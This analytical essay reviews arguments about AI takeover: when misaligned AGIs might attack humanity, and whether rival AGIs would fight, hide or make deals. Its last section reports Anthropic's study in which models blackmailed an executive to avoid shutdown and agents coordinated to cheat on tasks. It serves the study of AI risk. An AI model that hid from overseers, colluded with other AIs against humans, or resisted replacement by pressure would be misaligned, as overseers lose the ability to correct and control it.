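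The prediction of early attacks also depends on the shape of the curves. With fixed growth rates, an AGI whose power grows slightly faster than its competition waits for years, while one whose power grows slightly slower attacks immediately. But real growth rates change. If the slower AGI expects its growth rate to jump from 1.5 to 3 after year 3, waiting until about year 6 gives it a 1.5% overall chance of success, which is better than attacking at once. titotal acknowledges this and mentions other possible curves, including one that levels off at a low probability and one that rises in steps.

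A more serious gap is that the AGI in the model decides alone. Suppose another AGI's failed attack in year 3 cuts b from 2 to 1.2. The first AGI benefits from the slowdown without having made the failed attack itself, and its best chance rises to about 2.7%. It might also let another AGI fight humanity and join only the final war. By year 3 there are effectively eight AGIs, so hiding is better than attacking immediately if the AGI thinks the others have more than an 8% chance of having beaten humanity by then. If every AGI hopes that another will go first, there could be considerably fewer attacks.

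titotal mentions that failed attacks might lead people to tighten security, which would lower the survivors' odds against humanity as well as slow the arrival of rivals. Whether patience pays then depends on which effect is larger. A ban on new AIs that leaves existing ones running is roughly what a patient AGI would want. The argument for early attack seems strongest for the test builds, because an AGI that its developers will replace next week cannot wait for somebody else to move.

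### Attacking by mistake

RobertM doubted that AIs would rebel prematurely at all. An AI that did so would have to be smart enough to have goals and pursue them, but not smart enough to realise that it would fail. RobertM thought this range of intelligence was "probably extremely narrow", and was not sure it existed for AIs built on language models, since those already know how such attempts tend to turn out.

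The objection doesn't apply to the kamikaze AGI, which attacks even though it knows it will probably fail. But that is rational only for something like a maximiser, which values a tiny chance of ruling the universe more than a quiet existence. For other AIs, titotal needs a different reason to attack early. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024) argues that some will do so because they misjudge their chances. The name comes from a video of the online game World of Warcraft in which a player charges in while the team is still planning and gets everybody killed.

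titotal imagines 1,000 AIs plotting in secret. Each estimates how long it must prepare to have, say, an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten years, and the estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds of them lie between eight and twelve. But the first attack comes from the most overconfident AI, typically after about 3.8 years. With ten AIs it typically comes after 7.5 years, and only with three is there a decent chance that it comes on time.

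An early attack becomes more likely as the number of AIs grows. If each AI is as likely to guess too low as too high, and their errors are independent, the chance that none attacks early is one in eight for three AIs and one in 1,024 for ten.

In a second simulation, developers release better and better AIs over five years. The preparation an AI needs falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of the AIs' estimates falls from three years to one, so the first AIs released are the worst forecasters. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker was 7.6 years too early.

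titotal did find a case in which the AIs win. The releases are spread over 50 years, the preparation time falls from 100 years to one, and the standard deviation falls from ten years to 0.1. Here even the overconfident early AIs plan for so many decades that fast, accurate ones overtake them. When titotal started the preparation time at 70 years instead of 100, the first attack was premature again.

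This is a good answer to RobertM if the AIs are varied. A range of ability that includes only one AI in a thousand is wide enough when there are many thousands of AIs. But copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake, so a thousand of them may behave more like three independent plotters. They could also share a tendency to be too cautious. titotal grants that some AIs might wait until they were 99.999% sure of victory, but sees no reason why all of them would.

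titotal argues that an AGI could badly misjudge its chances, since very clever people can be foolish outside their own field, as the chess champion Bobby Fischer was about conspiracy theories. Developers remove the flaws that hurt an AI at its job, which does not normally include world conquest. Erich, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The bullseye framework*, replied that the job might involve similar skills, because developers may well train AIs to plan strategically, run large organisations and do cybersecurity. Erich thought that running a multinational corporation and taking control of humanity overlap much more than playing chess and having true beliefs about conspiracies do. If so, training may also remove some of the bad judgement that titotal's argument relies on.

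### Would anyone heed the warning?

titotal expects even small attacks to have large effects. The 11 September attacks killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for 20 years, and the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for decades despite a fairly low death toll. Grilo illustrated how much such reactions could reduce the risk. Suppose that AI kills one person a year, and that society's response makes each doubling of the death toll half as likely. The annual risk of human extinction is then about one in eight billion. That figure is really the assumption restated, because halving the likelihood at each doubling makes a disaster that kills eight billion people one eight-billionth as likely as one that kills a single person.

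If Anyone Builds It rejects such a smooth scale. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. A superintelligence would leave no chance of recovery, so a warning shot would almost have to come from a much dumber AI, and developers could explain it away. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies might say they had to hurry and build better AI to defend against pandemics. On this account, the response to the warning signs up to August 2025 was "a collective shrug", and COVID did not lead the world to ban the riskiest research on viruses, although experts had not ruled out a laboratory leak.

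The same page does say that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had prepared for one. Its example is also 11 September, after which the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, sets similar conditions in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. People must already know that such an event would confirm the danger, they must recognise it quickly, and it must point to what they should do next.

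A weak first attack might meet none of these conditions. In titotal's story illustrating the principle, people dismiss the early escapes as bad malware and ban most AI development only after several rounds of killings. titotal concedes that one inept attack could create a false sense of security, but cannot imagine people ignoring a series of increasingly strong ones.

Another commenter on the forum's copy of *The bullseye framework* doubted that a warning would matter even if people took it seriously. A weak AI might attack because it expects stronger AIs to stop it if it waits. If those AIs are hostile, humanity has very little time left, and if they are friendly, humanity was going to be safe anyway. The argument leaves out rivals that are neither friendly nor strong enough to conquer anything. An alpha version of an AI loses everything it values when a slightly different beta replaces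 it, even if beta is just as weak. If alpha attacks to prevent this, it could reveal the danger years before any AI is able to win.

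## Would rival AGIs fight or make a deal?

To show why alliances between AGIs would soon end in betrayal, titotal uses a payoff table for two AGIs that can attack each other or wait and grow stronger together. The numbers are best read as each AGI's percentage chance of winning everything in the end, with the first AGI's chance given first:

| | Second AGI waits | Second AGI attacks |
|---|---|---|
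| **First AGI waits** | 50, 50 | 10, 51 |
| **First AGI attacks** | 51, 10 | 20, 20 |

If both wait, they are sure to defeat humanity and then have equal chances in the final war. But each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking is worth 51 instead of 50 if the rival waits, and 20 instead of 10 if the rival attacks. So both attack and get 20 each, instead of the 50 each they would get if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory example of two rational players who end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

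When both AGIs attack, there is a 60% chance that neither wins, which is presumably good news for humans unless a third AGI benefits. Even when only one attacks, there is a 39% chance that both lose. Striking first is therefore a large risk, worth taking only if surprise gives the attacker a huge advantage. With these numbers, the attacker must win at least 82% of the cases where one of the two wins, up from 50% if both wait. titotal's figure of 51 implies 84%. If surprise raised the attacker's share only to 75%, attacking would be worth about 46 and waiting would be better.

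titotal suggests some sources of such an advantage, such as a head start in building nanofactories or a surprise hack of the rival's source code. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a LessWrong post, describes a similar dilemma among AGIs that obey human orders. Many AGIs face a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once, and the first to attack probably wins by hiding and improving its own intelligence. Neither post establishes how large the advantage would be, and the dilemma depends on it.

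### Red and blue paperclips

The main objection to "AGI Battle Royale", raised by a commenter called Robi, is that enemies can make a deal. In a values handshake, AIs avoid fighting by agreeing to pursue a compromise goal weighted by their power. Robi suggested that an AI maximising red paperclips and one maximising blue paperclips could both make purple ones, or fill 70% of the universe with red and 30% with blue. LessWrong's entry on *Values handshakes* quotes an example by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a paperclip AI from Earth meets a thumbtack AI from the Andromeda galaxy. If they fight, either could be wiped out, both must spend resources on weapons, and even the winner may be badly weakened.

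The purple paperclips are a poor compromise if each AI counts only its own colour, because then both get nothing. The 70–30 split avoids that problem. Because a universe is easy to divide, the split also undermines titotal's claim that only one goal can win.

Another commenter supported Robi with a well-known theory from political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, since war harms both sides and they could agree on its likely result without fighting. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls this set of splits the bargaining range.

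The bargaining range exists because fighting destroys value, and it gets wider if the parties dislike risk. A maximiser that values every extra paperclip equally is risk-neutral, which is enough for Fearon's result to hold. An AI with a bounded goal should be even easier to bargain with. If it wants only a million paperclips, a tiny share of the universe satisfies it completely, and it has no reason to gamble that share on a war.

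Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might fail to make a deal. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may face a commitment problem, in which both prefer a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. He is less convinced by a third reason, that some disputed things cannot be divided, because the parties can usually trade other goods or draw lots. He notes that Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

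Mau, another commenter, agreed that Fearon was relevant but asked whether hidden information and commitment problems weren't "really common". Someone replied that they are common among humans because human brains can't prove what they believe, but artificial brains could show each other their specifications. The commenter who brought up Fearon had also been thinking that future AIs might be better at trust and commitment, but conceded that the original comment was "not very substantiated".

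In a more hostile reply, a commenter called the handshake idea "basic and wrong". The commenter argued that two superpowers cannot simply sign a contract that guarantees world peace, and neither could two AIs, because each would keep scheming to get the other's share. But the commenter allowed that peace might come from something like mutually assured destruction. titotal does not appear to have joined the discussion.

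### Could the AGIs trust each other?

Reading each other's minds would help AIs with the problem of hidden information. Fearon gives the example of Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said so, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it. Two AIs that could verify each other's abilities without giving away their plans might avoid a war of this kind.

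AGIs in hiding would find it harder to start such a conversation. titotal points out that an AGI trying to win humans' trust has a strong incentive to report its rivals, which earns it goodwill and removes a competitor. An AGI that proposes an alliance therefore gives its rival evidence to report. The AGIs may also not understand each other well. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to conflict between humans and AIs, and expects misjudgements because AI abilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. An AI might not find another company's model much easier to interpret.

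Openness helps less with commitment problems, because in Fearon's examples these arise even when the two sides understand each other perfectly. He imagines two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. They also cannot build trust over repeated encounters, because the first betrayal would kill one of them.

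titotal's table describes much the same situation. Each AGI can get 51 by striking first, so each needs at least 51 from a deal, and there is only 100 to share. If a first strike were worth 49, a deal could hold, because any split that gave each side at least 49 would remove the temptation. The argument that alliances must fail thus depends on a difference of two points in numbers that titotal made up for illustration.

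Even at 49, the AGIs would not be entirely safe from each other. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so an AGI that puts the chance of the other striking above about 9% should strike first. Fearon thinks two states could easily resolve a problem like this by talking, but that is less reassuring when the parties are hiding from humans and each might inform on the other.

He also doubts that the advantage of striking first is often enough to cause a war by itself. Preventive war, in which a declining power attacks before its rival becomes stronger, seems more common to him, and it resembles titotal's conflict between software versions. Suppose version alpha has a 60% chance of winning a war against beta today but only a 10% chance next year, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the universe by fighting. Both would prefer a deal giving alpha 60% to fighting now. But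 next year a war would be worth nothing to alpha after those losses, so beta could offer it almost nothing and alpha would have to accept. Alpha attacks today because it can foresee that outcome.

In Fearon's model, the rising state can try to prevent the attack by making large concessions while it is still weak. Two AGIs in hiding have little to concede, because neither controls the universe yet. Beta could instead share its computing power or research so that alpha does not fall behind. Fearon cites European diplomacy as a precedent, where states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too.

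An AI might also solve the problem by rewriting itself, which no state can do. If beta replaced its own goal with a 60–40 compromise and alpha could confirm it, beta would no longer have a reason to cheat. This is the most promising version of the handshake, but each AI must be able to check that the other has really changed, has no unchanged copies elsewhere and will not change back. Because AIs might be able to do this, the comparison with superpowers does not show that a handshake is impossible. Early AGIs, which titotal expects to be buggy, may still be unable to manage one.

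### A deal does not stop the clock

Even a perfect deal would leave some pressure to act early. With N equally powerful AGIs, each would have a 1/N chance of winning a war for the universe, or would get 1/N of it in a peaceful split. A maximiser that values every paperclip equally would find the two options equally good, apart from the losses from the war.

So the calculations in the growth model hardly change. In titotal's first example, the AGI would get a guaranteed 6.8% of everything rather than a 6.8% chance of winning everything. In the kamikaze case, where rivals multiply faster than the AGI's power grows, each year of delay still cuts its prospects by 25%.

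To gain time, the AGIs would have to agree to stop new AGIs from appearing. If two AGIs in the kamikaze case managed this, each one's chance of defeating humanity would still start at 1% and grow by half every year, so after about 11 years they would be certain to win and could take half the universe each. The slow, patient takeover that titotal considers unlikely would then be rational again. But while still too weak to defeat humanity, the two AGIs would have to control what every AI company builds or persuade governments to ban new systems.

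### Where would humans fit in?

Yudkowsky argued in "AGI Ruin" (2022) that advanced AIs would coordinate with one another and leave humanity out, partly because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. Human rivals have made many deals of this sort. In 1494, Spain and Portugal agreed on a line dividing the lands beyond Europe between them, without consulting the people who lived there. But Yudkowsky's claim is about superintelligences, while "AGI Battle Royale" is about AGIs that still need years to match humanity. They could both be right if rivalry exposes most of the early AGIs before any can make a reliable deal.

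In "The Polarity Problem", the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humans would probably be safer with many superintelligences than with one. Suppose each AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side, and humans may also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

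Values handshakes make this argument stronger. If the AGIs divided the universe according to their power, and friendly AGIs held a tenth of that power, humanity would get something like a tenth of the universe for certain instead of a one-in-ten chance of surviving. But in "AGI Battle Royale", every AGI is a hostile maximiser, so none of them would represent humans in the deal. The argument also assumes that the AGIs' values vary independently. If all the companies train their models in similar ways, the AGIs may turn out all friendly or all hostile.

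Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that a long war between superintelligences could kill humans as bystanders, and that their conclusion might be reversed if such wars were likely enough. They also give reasons to doubt that many AGIs would survive. In their model, the leading AGI defeats the next one if it can prepare an attack before the other has both caught up and prepared a defence. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes three. A follower 15 days behind survives with 12 days to spare, but one 60 days behind is defeated. They tentatively think attacks will probably take less time than either catching up or preparing a defence, which makes the outcome they consider safer, with many AGIs surviving, the less likely one. titotal expects new AGIs to appear in quick succession, which would shorten the lag and make followers more likely to survive.

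The AI Futures Project's scenario gives a detailed example of a possible bargain. Agent-4, a misaligned American AI that expects its developers to shut it down, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The copy joins forces with the leading Chinese AI, which is also misaligned. The two share research and become so dependent on each other that neither can seize power alone, which discourages each from betraying the other. Later they estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and that this chance will shrink as a friendlier American AI called Elara-3 overtakes them.

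By titotal's logic, they should launch a kamikaze attack at this point, but they threaten one and negotiate instead. The Chinese AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps Earth and the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The three AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal, and it runs on most of the world's AI chips. titotal had argued that only another AGI could enforce such an agreement and that it would want to kill both parties. The scenario avoids this problem because the parties build the enforcer themselves.

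For the first few months of the deal, the world has to shut down about 90% of its AI computing power and accept intense surveillance. Data centres then come back gradually, but it takes nearly a year to make enough of the special chips that run Consensus-1. The scenario's author says the deal could plausibly have collapsed into world war, and gives ease of modelling as one reason for choosing the version in which it holds. The scenario identifies two things humans would need: a powerful AI that is really on their side, and a way to verify what the others are doing before the balance of power changes. It is not evidence that AIs would behave as it describes.

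Grilo also sees the risk of a takeover as dependent on differences in power. This fits Goldstein's worry that rapid jumps in AI capabilities would make bargains between humans and AIs hard to keep. An AI that will be much stronger next year cannot credibly promise to respect today's terms, so humans, like alpha, would have a reason to attack first. Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capabilities and measuring them more carefully. Governments could face a similar problem with each other before any AI has interests of its own. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that states might attack a rival to stop it from developing superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems.

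Another commenter on "AGI Battle Royale" was less worried about deals among AIs, and compared a series of handshakes "correlated with what humans want" to the way human values change between generations. The comparison works only if the deals are in fact correlated with what humans want, and a deal between two kinds of paperclip maximiser would not be.

### Do current models fight their replacements?

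Anthropic's June 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment" tested something close to alpha's situation. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of a fictional business. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and replace it, and that the same executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

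The researchers also separated the threat of replacement from a conflict between the model's goal and the company's, and either could lead to harmful behaviour without the other. titotal's theory predicts that a maximiser will resist a successor with a different goal, so the effect of goal conflict fits the theory fairly well. Resistance without a goal conflict fits less well, unless the model assumed its successor would do the job worse. The model could also have been imitating the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back.

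The scenarios were artificial and left the models few other options. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it said it believed the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it said it was being tested. The models also acted against the humans who planned to replace them, and they had no opportunity to bargain with their successor. The swarms of agents that Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien describe, which coordinated to cheat on their tasks, are more relevant to relations between AIs. They suggest that AIs can cooperate against their overseers, at least when they share a goal. But cheating on a task together requires far less trust than dividing a universe, and the swarms don't show whether AIs with incompatible goals would cooperate.
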